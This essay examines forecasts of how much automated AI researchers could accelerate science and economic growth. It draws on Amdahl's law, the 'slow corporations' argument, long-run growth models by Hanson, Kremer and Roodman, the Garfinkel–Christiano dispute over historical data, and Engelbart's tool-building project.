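| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
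|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If a ten-year project is 80% thinking and thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the eight years of thinking shrink to about three days. The other two years remain, so the project runs about five times as fast. Making thinking a million times faster would save less than three more days. At that point, the share of the project that is thinking matters far more than the speed of thinking. With thinking 1,000 times faster, raising that share from 80% to 99% increases the overall speedup from 5-fold to 91-fold.

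Few people have measured this share. Yudkowsky points out that most laboratories close overnight so that their researchers can sleep. If equipment were the main limit, he argues, they would run it around the clock, as astronomers and particle physicists do. This is decent indirect evidence that most laboratories have instruments to spare, but weaker evidence about how long researchers wait for results, because a cell culture that may take three weeks keeps growing in its incubator while the biologists are at home.

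Amdahl's law also assumes that fast researchers would follow the same plan as slow ones. They would probably change it, because thinking would take them little time compared with experiments. For example, they could get more out of existing data. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. It took them another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. During those years the field lacked an idea more than an instrument, although biologists also had to run experiments to learn how the system worked.

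Simulation could replace other experiments. If it removed three-quarters of the two years of waiting in the ten-year project, the gain from thousand-fold thinking would rise from 5-fold to about 20-fold. In 2013 Yudkowsky hoped that a machine could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone and then use proteins to build fast new tools. AlphaFold has since made predicting the shapes largely routine, but the tools have not followed. A simulation also needs data to check it against. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that AI will not predict drug trial results with anything close to certainty without large amounts of good data from humans.

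Developers can assign automated researchers to fields that need little equipment, such as mathematics and software. This would raise the number of discoveries, perhaps quickly, but it would do less to help develop new batteries or cures.

Lastly, the researchers could improve their equipment. Yudkowsky notes that nobody has had much reason to build very fast laboratory robots while research has been limited by the speed of human thought. Once researchers spend most of their time waiting for equipment, building faster instruments becomes the best use of their effort. He concedes that people take much longer to build an instrument than to rewrite an algorithm, so the first fast researchers might spend what feels to them like a long time waiting for better tools.

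### Slow corporations

AI researchers run their experiments on computers, but they still have to wait for the results. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland consider how much faster AI research would go with automated researchers. They compare three imaginary companies that can each use the same total amount of computing, equal to ten million H100s (a common AI chip) running for a year.

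| Company | Researchers and engineers | Time available | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | No one above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | Like a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company once it has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. At that speed, each AI researcher would get 50 years of working time in one calendar year.

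Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. They think the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big, so they expect progress in algorithms to become at least 10 times faster, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would struggle badly but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the exact point where extra labour stops helping. Chan and colleagues make a shorter version of the argument, that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today or if they worked a tenth as fast.

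One explanation is that any work that includes a fixed amount of waiting behaves this way. By Amdahl's law, a project that is 80% thinking takes 40 times as long if its researchers become 50 times slower, but finishes only 4.6 times sooner if they become 50 times faster. So a large slowdown from slower researchers doesn't imply a large speedup from faster ones. For 50 times faster thinking to produce the 20-fold gain by itself, thinking would have to make up about 97% of the work. More and better researchers might reach that gain with a smaller share of thinking, for instance by choosing experiments well enough to need fewer of them.

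Greenblatt and Lifland compare this kind of asymmetry to a wheat field, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times more water hardly helps. They doubt it matters much here. Between 2012 and 2025, the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold and the field kept advancing, which suggests to them that labour and computing don't have to stay in a narrow balance. They also imagine aliens who do AI research 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens could likewise argue that becoming as fast as humans would help their research, and they would be right. Without some absolute measure of how close research is to its limits, humans can't tell that their own position is different.

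The share of time spent waiting could provide such a measure. In the 80% example, researchers 50 times slower than humans would spend 99.5% of their time thinking, so they could predict that extra speed would help them a lot. Humans who found that they spent 80% of their time thinking could predict a smaller gain. Greenblatt and Lifland do say that experiments that vary the amount of labour could settle the question.

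In a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R and D* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that researchers learn mostly from experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't afford many more of these than they could in 2012, because the biggest runs have grown too. Greenblatt replied that automated researchers could aim for a smaller system and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this might give up the equivalent of four years of progress in algorithms, which he thought acceptable. His reply works only if researchers can learn what they need to know from smaller systems. The reader doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

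Another reader pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no established way to use them. A company that suddenly lost most of its staff time would struggle, but one that had always worked under those conditions would have automated far more of its experiments. The second company is the fairer comparison, and nobody knows how well it would do. This makes the guess of a tenth less reliable, and the rest of the argument depends on that guess.

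Training runs also delay research. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more, which would be over 12 years to a researcher working at 50 times human speed. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much this can improve a model.

### Whether a gain in speed happens only once

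In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson made a different objection, which applies even if nobody has to wait for anything. He argued that faster calculation makes certain kinds of production cheaper, so world output jumps once but has no reason to grow faster afterwards.

Speeding up ordinary production brings a one-time gain. For example, a bank that starts processing payments in half the time cuts its costs once. Faster researchers, however, make more discoveries every year for as long as they stay fast. Whether growth stays higher depends on whether later discoveries are harder to make.

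Suppose technology doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles, which currently takes 20 years because research effort keeps growing. Then all researchers become five times faster overnight. Over the next 20 years, technology improves sixfold instead of twofold. It improves 2.7-fold in the 20 years after that, then 2.25-fold, and the pace keeps falling towards a doubling every 20 years. In the long run, technology is about five times as advanced as it would have been and grows at the old rate. Hanson's conclusion holds in this example, but only after decades of faster progress. If discoveries did not get harder, the faster growth would be permanent.

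The conclusion fails if researchers can keep using their speed to become faster, as in the speed explosion. Each improvement would still be a one-time gain, but the gains could come quickly if the generation time were short. Yudkowsky's argument in the 1990s relied on faster chips, but by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more. Some of the improvements would also have to speed up experiments, because under Amdahl's law, a second thousand-fold gain in thinking speed achieves almost nothing in a project that is only 80% thinking.

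Yudkowsky also considers a broader version of the objection. Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees, but this may be because they crossed a single threshold, such as being able to pass on knowledge through language. If so, a mind better than a human one might not bring another leap. He replies that all progress consists of one-time gains, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that he sees no reason for these gains to end with a species as young as ours. People still lack some abilities, such as copying a skill directly from one mind to another, which makes further thresholds plausible. But he admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute them.

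### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast that tries to allow for slow experiments. In October 2024 he predicted that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He used the term to mean millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The 5 to 10 years would begin once such AI existed, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

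The tenfold figure rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A few people make these discoveries, often several each, and he takes this as a sign that talent matters more than lengthy trial and error. He also thinks that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI systems could pursue them in parallel. The forecast therefore relies on the number and ability of the AI systems at least as much as on their speed.

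He doesn't predict a hundredfold gain because experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although the average rate would be about the same, a decade leaves room for several rounds of slow experiments that wouldn't fit in a single year.

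In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader complained that his forecast assumes AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for a decade. Another quoted a footnote in which Amodei says that AI will probably help create better AI, but that extra intelligence will bring diminishing returns. Most other critics think the forecast is too fast, mainly because of clinical trials.

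Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, has in effect applied Amdahl's law to drug development. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*, he said that a finished drug candidate takes about 12 years to reach approval. AI could sharply cut the roughly 40% of that time spent handling information and running operations, but the rest, which goes to animal tests, cell models and human trials, will not shrink much. Removing the 40% entirely would leave 7.2 years, making the process only about 1.7 times as fast. Narasimhan expects it to take seven or eight years.

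Amodei had anticipated the point about trials and blamed much of their length on drugs that barely work, because doctors need large, long studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within nine months, but researchers running a vaccine trial can count infections within weeks. Asimov Press notes that for chronic diseases the most important outcomes, such as disability, organ failure and death, can take years to appear. A trial of a very effective Alzheimer's drug would need fewer patients, but researchers would still have to wait for the untreated patients to decline.

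Anthropic's staff have described similar limits. SiliconANGLE (October 2025) reported that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads the company's work in biology, said AI couldn't speed up clinical trials. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that its model Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. It adds that much of the work of speeding up drug development has more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability.

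Amodei told investors in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called this impossible. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* agreed with him because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing. At that pace, the cures would have to enter trials by about 2029 to arrive in time. The same article reported that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, had not yet begun human trials.

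The critics' figures measure how long it takes to develop one drug. Amodei's 2024 forecast was about total progress, which could rise tenfold if companies tested ten times as many good drugs at once, even if each took seven years. That would require many more patients, doctors and factories, and the extra drugs would still take several years to reach anyone. This delay makes the promise to investors much harder to defend than the original forecast.

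### How fast current models work

Amodei's figures for the speed of AI vary. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the range of 10 to 100 times human speed for a future system. Later in the essay he wrote that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and then supposed that they would take ten mental actions for every human one.

A language model's speed per token is different from its speed per task. Tokens are fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. A model that generates 100 tokens per second produces 4,500 words a minute, about 30 times as many as a person speaks. But if it has to write ten times as many words as a person would need to solve the same problem, it is only three times faster at the task. Waiting for other software or starting again after a mistake may slow it further.

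The time savings reported for individual tasks in 2026 vary widely. The cut described in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) makes review about nine times faster. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders claim a much greater gain for writing up clinical trials, from "months to minutes". Both are a seller's examples of tasks that suit its product, and the months probably include time when nobody was working on the draft.

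Some of the examples may not show serial speed. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Claude analysed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour. If Claude took them one at a time, it averaged less than 36 seconds on each. If 100 copies worked side by side, each could have taken most of the hour. Anthropic also says that Claude took minutes to help a researcher find viral contamination that his team had missed for a year. The team probably did not spend that year looking for it, so the example may be better evidence of what Claude can notice than of how fast it works.

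Speed also doesn't help with tasks a model can't do. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took experts seconds in 2023. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

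## The long record of economic growth

Forecasters who distrust thought experiments about fast minds can use past economic growth instead, but their conclusions depend on how far back they look. Steady growth in US income per person over the past 150 years suggests that AI will have little effect on growth. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth in world output has sped up enormously, which suggests that it could do so again. People who take the longer view also disagree about whether growth rose in a few sudden jumps or through continuous feedback between population and technology.

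### Steady growth since 1870

At 2% a year, income per person doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold in 150. American income per person has stayed close to this trend since 1870, apart from a fall in the Great Depression and a rebound during the Second World War. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that many inventions of the period, such as better scientific equipment, also automated part of research. Apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

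Perhaps the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%, because the boost from each one faded. If so, AI could matter as much as electricity did and still leave the growth rate unchanged. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) gives two further reasons to expect slow growth worldwide. Population growth is falling, and countries grow more slowly once they catch up with the richest, as Japan did. A forecaster who relied on these facts would expect world economic growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century.

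But growth of 2% can't have lasted long by historical standards. If incomes had grown that fast since the year 1, they would now be more than 100 million billion times as high. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) reports that growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will push growth above 2%.

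Recent growth may be linear rather than exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. If an index starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows 2% in the first year but only 1% a year by the time it reaches 200. If this pattern holds, extrapolating a constant percentage would overestimate future productivity. However, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so a forecast that extended the trend of the 1820s would have missed the increase around 1830.

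### Sudden jumps between growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) describes economic history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each with its own constant rate. He fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. A sum of four exponential curves came within 1.8% of the data on average. The best hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, had an average error of 10% and would have reached infinity in 2004.

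One of the four curves, which doubled every 58 years, didn't match any obvious historical period. Hanson therefore tried three curves, with an extra parameter for how abruptly each gave way to the next. He preferred this version, which fitted slightly better.

| Growth mode | Became dominant | Output doubles every | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | |
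| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

The date of 2020 looks odd because the fitted transition from farming to industry is very gradual. Hanson interpreted the observed doubling time of about 15 years as a blend of the farming and industry growth modes.

If the next growth mode brings a similar speedup, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such a transition likely within a century. But these figures come from very few past transitions and depend heavily on how he joined the curves. The four-curve version gives doubling times between about 2.6 weeks and four years. In June 1998 he had announced a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to an email list. The abstract of a later version puts the doubling time in days.

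Hanson also checked what the curves would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-curve version predicted only 22-fold. Since then, his preferred version has overestimated growth. Its parameters imply that world output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the four-curve version implies about 2.4-fold, but Roodman reports that output only doubled.

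The steady 2% is nevertheless weak evidence against a jump of this kind. Hanson suggests that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size or a certain technology before it can start, and that it begins in a sector too small to affect the total. In his illustration, the new mode raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, so growth of 4% would become about 4.2%. Within six years of that change, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He adds that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them, so a fast-growing sector isn't by itself evidence of a new mode.

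Hanson repeated the argument in a 2008 essay, *Outside View of Singularity*. He counted "perhaps four" past transitions, to animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which arrived with little warning. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* quotes this passage and disputes his choice of reference class. Even if one accepts his choice, the list shows that growth modes can change but doesn't explain why they did.

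### More people, more ideas

Kremer's explanation is that a larger population produces more ideas, and those ideas can feed a larger population. In his simplest model, output is *A* × *p*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and α is less than 1 because land is limited. Income per person is *A* × *p*^(α − 1), so at a given level of technology it falls as population grows. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that whenever income rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to it. In the long run, better technology therefore increases the population but not income per person.

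He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then improve technology at twice the rate, so technology grows at a rate of *g* × *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Under the Malthusian assumption, population grows 1 / (1 − α) times as fast as technology, or at a rate of *g* × *p* / (1 − α).

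The growth rate of population is thus proportional to population itself, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and population reaches infinity at a finite date. The speed explosion follows the same arithmetic, with faster processors in place of a growing number of people.

Ideas cross borders, so the model doesn't imply that populous countries should be the most advanced. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology that others invented. He found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and hence more people to begin with, had faster technological change.

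To test the model over time, Kremer compared the world's population with its growth rate in 37 periods since one million BC. On average, the growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year until the next estimate | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
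| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.38% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, but this figure mostly reflects the past few centuries, when growth was high enough to affect the calculation. Around 5000 BC, population grew about ten times as fast as the line implies.

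Roodman fitted a similar curve to world output instead of population. In his equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power *B*. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, and if it is above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date. He added random shocks with lasting effects, such as an epidemic that might delay an invention by centuries. Using data since 10,000 BC, he estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

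With that value, the growth rate rises by 46% each time output doubles, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019. The next doublings would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and infinitely many doublings would be complete by around 2060. Roodman's median date is 2047, which is earlier because his fitted curve implies faster growth today than the world has had. He puts the chance that output never explodes at about 10⁻⁶⁹.

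Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. He doesn't believe output will become infinite, but it might rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. The tiny probability applies only if the equation is right and stays right. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve for population, which reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date presumably chosen in jest. The actual world population is a little over eight billion.

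### Why the loop broke

Kremer's explanation for the failure of such projections was that population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and incomes start to rise. Extra money means fewer deaths and more children when incomes are low, but at high incomes people have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend longer in education. This fall in births is part of the demographic transition.

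World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1% by 2020. Kremer's line would imply growth of more than 4% a year for a population of eight billion. New ideas kept raising output, but the extra output no longer made the population grow ever faster.

The break in the loop may also explain the steady 2% growth. Kremer shows that if discoveries become harder as technology advances, a population growing at a constant rate eventually produces technology that also grows at a constant rate. Growth would then have stopped accelerating and become steady after births stopped responding to output. Against this account, Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. But Americans also use ideas from abroad, and a growing share of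 people has worked in research, so one country's population is a rough guide to the number of people who develop the technology it uses.

Growth has also paused before, with no population growth between 200 and 400 in Kremer's figures and a decline in the fourteenth century during the Black Death. Roodman notes in an article for Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked, that past slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation. The present slowdown is harder to dismiss as noise because world output has doubled three or four times since 1960 without its growth speeding up. The economy of the year 200 needed many centuries to double, so two centuries without growth were a brief interruption by comparison. The hyperbola was therefore a poor guide to the past 60 years, and it is likely to remain one unless something restores the feedback loop.

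### How much the early data can show

All these long-run fits need figures for times when nobody counted the world's population or measured its output. DeLong (1998) built the output series that Hanson used by combining population figures with estimates of income per person. Those income estimates start in 1820, and DeLong inferred earlier incomes from population growth, so for most of history the output series is largely derived from population estimates.

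Kremer took most of his population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and DeLong took his from Kremer. The best-known alternative series, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, also relies heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). When two of these series agree, it is often because they use the same guess.

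Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, considers any result based on McEvedy and Jones's population atlas unreliable. He notes that they often inferred the size of a population from their view of its economy, so using their figures to measure economic growth is partly circular. Kremer had considered this problem. He thought McEvedy and Jones assumed that population rises after a major invention and then levels off, which would make his theory harder to confirm. He may be right about the direction of the bias, but the figures could still be inaccurate.

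Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most detailed critique of the hyperbola. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He agreed that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. When he fitted a curve like Roodman's to population data up to 1700, the exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth. Adding later data doesn't settle whether there was an older trend, because a single jump after 1700 would also produce a positive exponent.

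The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1500 depends on the population estimate for the year 1. With Kremer's estimate of 170 million, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was instead 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed down. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended the hyperbola in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, accepted that errors of this size were likely.

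Christiano still favoured continuous but noisy acceleration. He argued that a model with three separate exponentials should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters. He also argued that it fits the more reliable data since 1500 very badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials. He also pointed out that crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, probably caused much of the population growth after 1500.

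Garfinkel expected jumps mainly because farming and industrial economies differ in so many ways, including their energy sources, education, legal institutions and use of organised research. Christiano objected that having many causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel replied that these factors did seem to change within a few centuries, perhaps because some set off others. For example, high wages in England may have encouraged labour-saving machines, which cheap coal could then power. This is plausible, but Garfinkel admitted that such explanations are never quite satisfying.

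Roodman joined the discussion and mostly agreed with Christiano. He objected that Garfinkel had focused on whether *B* equals 1, as in Kremer's model, when any value above 0 leads to a singularity. But he accepted that growth may have come in episodes. When fitted to data up to 1700, his model gave only about a one in ten chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. That is weak evidence against a smooth curve, but it is what one would expect if the Industrial Revolution was a jump.

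Garfinkel ended up rating the two accounts as about equally plausible, and Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth. The early figures are too poor to support a stronger conclusion. Christiano's forecast from history alone was "maybe, maybe not", which is still far from assuming that growth will stay at 2%.

### Rising growth with the same brains

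Both sides of this dispute agree that growth rose greatly in the past few centuries. Population grew by about 0.06% a year after the year 1 and by 2% a year in the 1960s, more than 30 times as fast. Growth in world output sped up even more, because incomes also rose. These figures support Hanson's 1998 point that growth can accelerate while human brains stay the same. Garfinkel suspects that human evolution drove much of the growth in the hunting era, which would make that era a less useful test.

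Larger populations, better institutions and better tools could all have contributed to economic growth. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky gives part of the credit to tools. He doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much progress, and emphasises that farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.

However, Kremer's evidence suggests that better technology isn't enough by itself to accelerate technological progress. He considered a model in which technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect. For the model to match the population record, each doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase anywhere near eightfold. Kremer concedes that the relationship could have changed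 over time, but he finds it more plausible that discoveries need people to make them.

If so, the record contains more evidence about automated researchers than Yudkowsky's argument implies. The microscope and the computer gave the same researchers better tools, whereas population growth is a case in which economic output supported more researchers. For a long time, population growth probably led to faster economic growth.

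### Researchers that investment can multiply

The demographic transition broke Kremer's loop because rich people choose to have fewer children. Companies that earn more from AI, by contrast, have an incentive to buy more chips and the money to do so. A comment on *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, a blog post about Kremer's loop, similarly argues that population growth need no longer be the main constraint because AI systems can copy themselves. If the copies can do research, output can again fund more researchers, who raise output further.

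This loop could also run much faster. A human population that grows at 2% a year needs 35 years to double, and each new person needs about two decades to become a researcher. The world's population took 12,000 years to grow 2,000-fold, from four million to eight billion. The ten-million-fold growth in computing power for AI research that Greenblatt and Lifland cite took 13 years. Human researchers used most of that computing power, so this growth did not yet close the loop, but it shows how quickly investment can expand the supply of chips.

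Better software adds to the effect because it lets the same chips run more copies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this changes a standard equation for the growth of ideas. In the usual version, the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on existing technology. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows because new ideas become harder to find. For AI, the amount of research labour is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, and the research improves that efficiency. Each advance therefore increases the labour available for the next. If this gain outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas, the model again produces hyperbolic growth, but in AI efficiency rather than world output.

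The extra people in Kremer's loop had ideas, but they also grew food, dug mines and built ships. An AI system that only does research might discover better ways to do this work but leave people to carry it out, and their slower pace would hold output back.

The historical growth curve also doesn't give a date for the feedback loop that automated researchers might create. Roodman's 2047 date is based on a rate of growth that human births and human research set over thousands of years, and the feedback loop between them had already been broken for decades. With automated researchers, the timing would depend on how quickly investment can produce more of them and on how much harder each discovery is than the last.

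## How much earlier research tools sped up research

The history of research tools offers some evidence about how much harder each discovery is than the last, which partly determines how fast automated researchers could improve one another. Long-run growth figures can't isolate the effect of tools, because population and institutions changed at the same time. Case histories and natural experiments isolate it better, because some people got a new tool years before others did. Most of these studies show that the tool helped its users, but few measure whether a whole field moved faster.

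### Engelbart's tools for making tools

The engineer Douglas Engelbart made one of the most deliberate attempts to speed up research by improving its tools. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart (1962) proposed that computers could make people better at solving complex problems. Most computers of the time processed stacks of punched cards, but he imagined a user who sits at a screen, rearranges sentences with a light pen, and links each claim to the claims that support it. The computer, which its users call "the Clerk", draws the whole argument as a network and checks new statements for inconsistencies, but it is less intelligent than any human helper they would hire.

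Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. It is fairly easy to tell whether a programmer has improved, because a program either works or doesn't. The research also required a lot of programming, so any success would speed up the next round of research. He called this feedback "regenerative", since the researchers would be "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong". He had previously wanted careful experiments with trained subjects, but the prospect of this feedback changed his mind, and he suggested "turning loose" four to six people to build tools for their own programming.

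He expected large gains to come from many small changes. In notes on the report, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2015) explains that people build complicated skills out of simple ones, so a slight improvement in a simple skill can improve every skill that depends on it. Moving a sentence with a keystroke saves only a few seconds, but a writer who can easily try ten arrangements may end up with a better argument. Nielsen adds that a deeply committed person with bad tools often achieves more than an uncommitted person with great ones.

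Engelbart got his laboratory, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, who had never seen a mouse before.

Forty years later, Hanson used the project to test the idea of an intelligence explosion, at the start of the online debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These relations can form loops, and when a loop is short and strong, its tools may improve together very quickly for a while. Such bursts usually run out. By his count, at most three in history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

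Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool that plans to trigger such a burst in private. It would use its tools to improve its tools, sell almost nothing, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to take over most industries. He asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Of the people he knew of, Engelbart had come closest to trying it, although Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world.

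The team did not come close to doing so. Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008) recounts that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his staff dispersed. Their tools don't seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much. In his view, a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI systems should escape this problem.

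Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was "insufficiently recursive". A word processor helps a writer move text around, but the writer still has to come up with good sentences and arguments. Suppose Engelbart expected his tools to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, and only part of that would go into making better tools. His team also depended on outsiders for most of its progress. If a laboratory creates 1% of the technology it uses, a 50% increase in its own productivity adds only 0.5% to its overall progress.

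Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Suppose a compiler improves itself and can then do 20% more in the same time. It uses the extra time to find further improvements, which bring the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, until it levels off at 25%. The compiler gets faster but doesn't become able to look for new kinds of improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have gone differently if each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised his IQ by a point.

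Hanson found these estimates too low. Yudkowsky had guessed that a computer gives people a 10% advantage, and Hanson asked whether he really believed that modern office workers had only that much advantage over those of the 1950s, even when the work was making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was only interested in gains that people could reinvest in further gains. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, and noted that some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor used mainly from the keyboard.

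Neither man had measured how much faster Engelbart's team worked, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right. If research depended mostly on human brains, which the tools could not improve, as Yudkowsky argued, an automated researcher removes the obstacle. If progress needs thousands of small insights from a large community, a single AI system would face the same obstacle as Engelbart. A developer could run millions of copies, but they might make the same mistakes and notice the same things, unlike a community of users with very different needs.

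Some readers of the debate objected that the plan had worked. The mouse, hypertext and networked computers spread across the world, and engineers used them to design better computers. In their view, society as a whole carried out the UberTool plan, and its growth since then is the explosion. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity is growing explosively compared with the rest of the living world, but he was asking whether a single AI system could grow explosively compared with humanity.

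Engelbart later described the mouse and the windowing system as "secondary derivatives" of his plan. The plan also called for networks of organisations that would collaborate on improving how they worked, and for people to change their skills and procedures along with their tools. The world seems to have adopted his devices much more fully than this strategy. But even if society did carry out the plan, economic growth stayed at its usual rate throughout. This suggests that using tools to build better tools doesn't produce runaway growth as long as people are the ones using them.

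### Printing and the growth of cities

Economists can measure the effect of a tool more reliably when it reaches some places earlier than others. Johannes Gutenberg built the first printing press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds.

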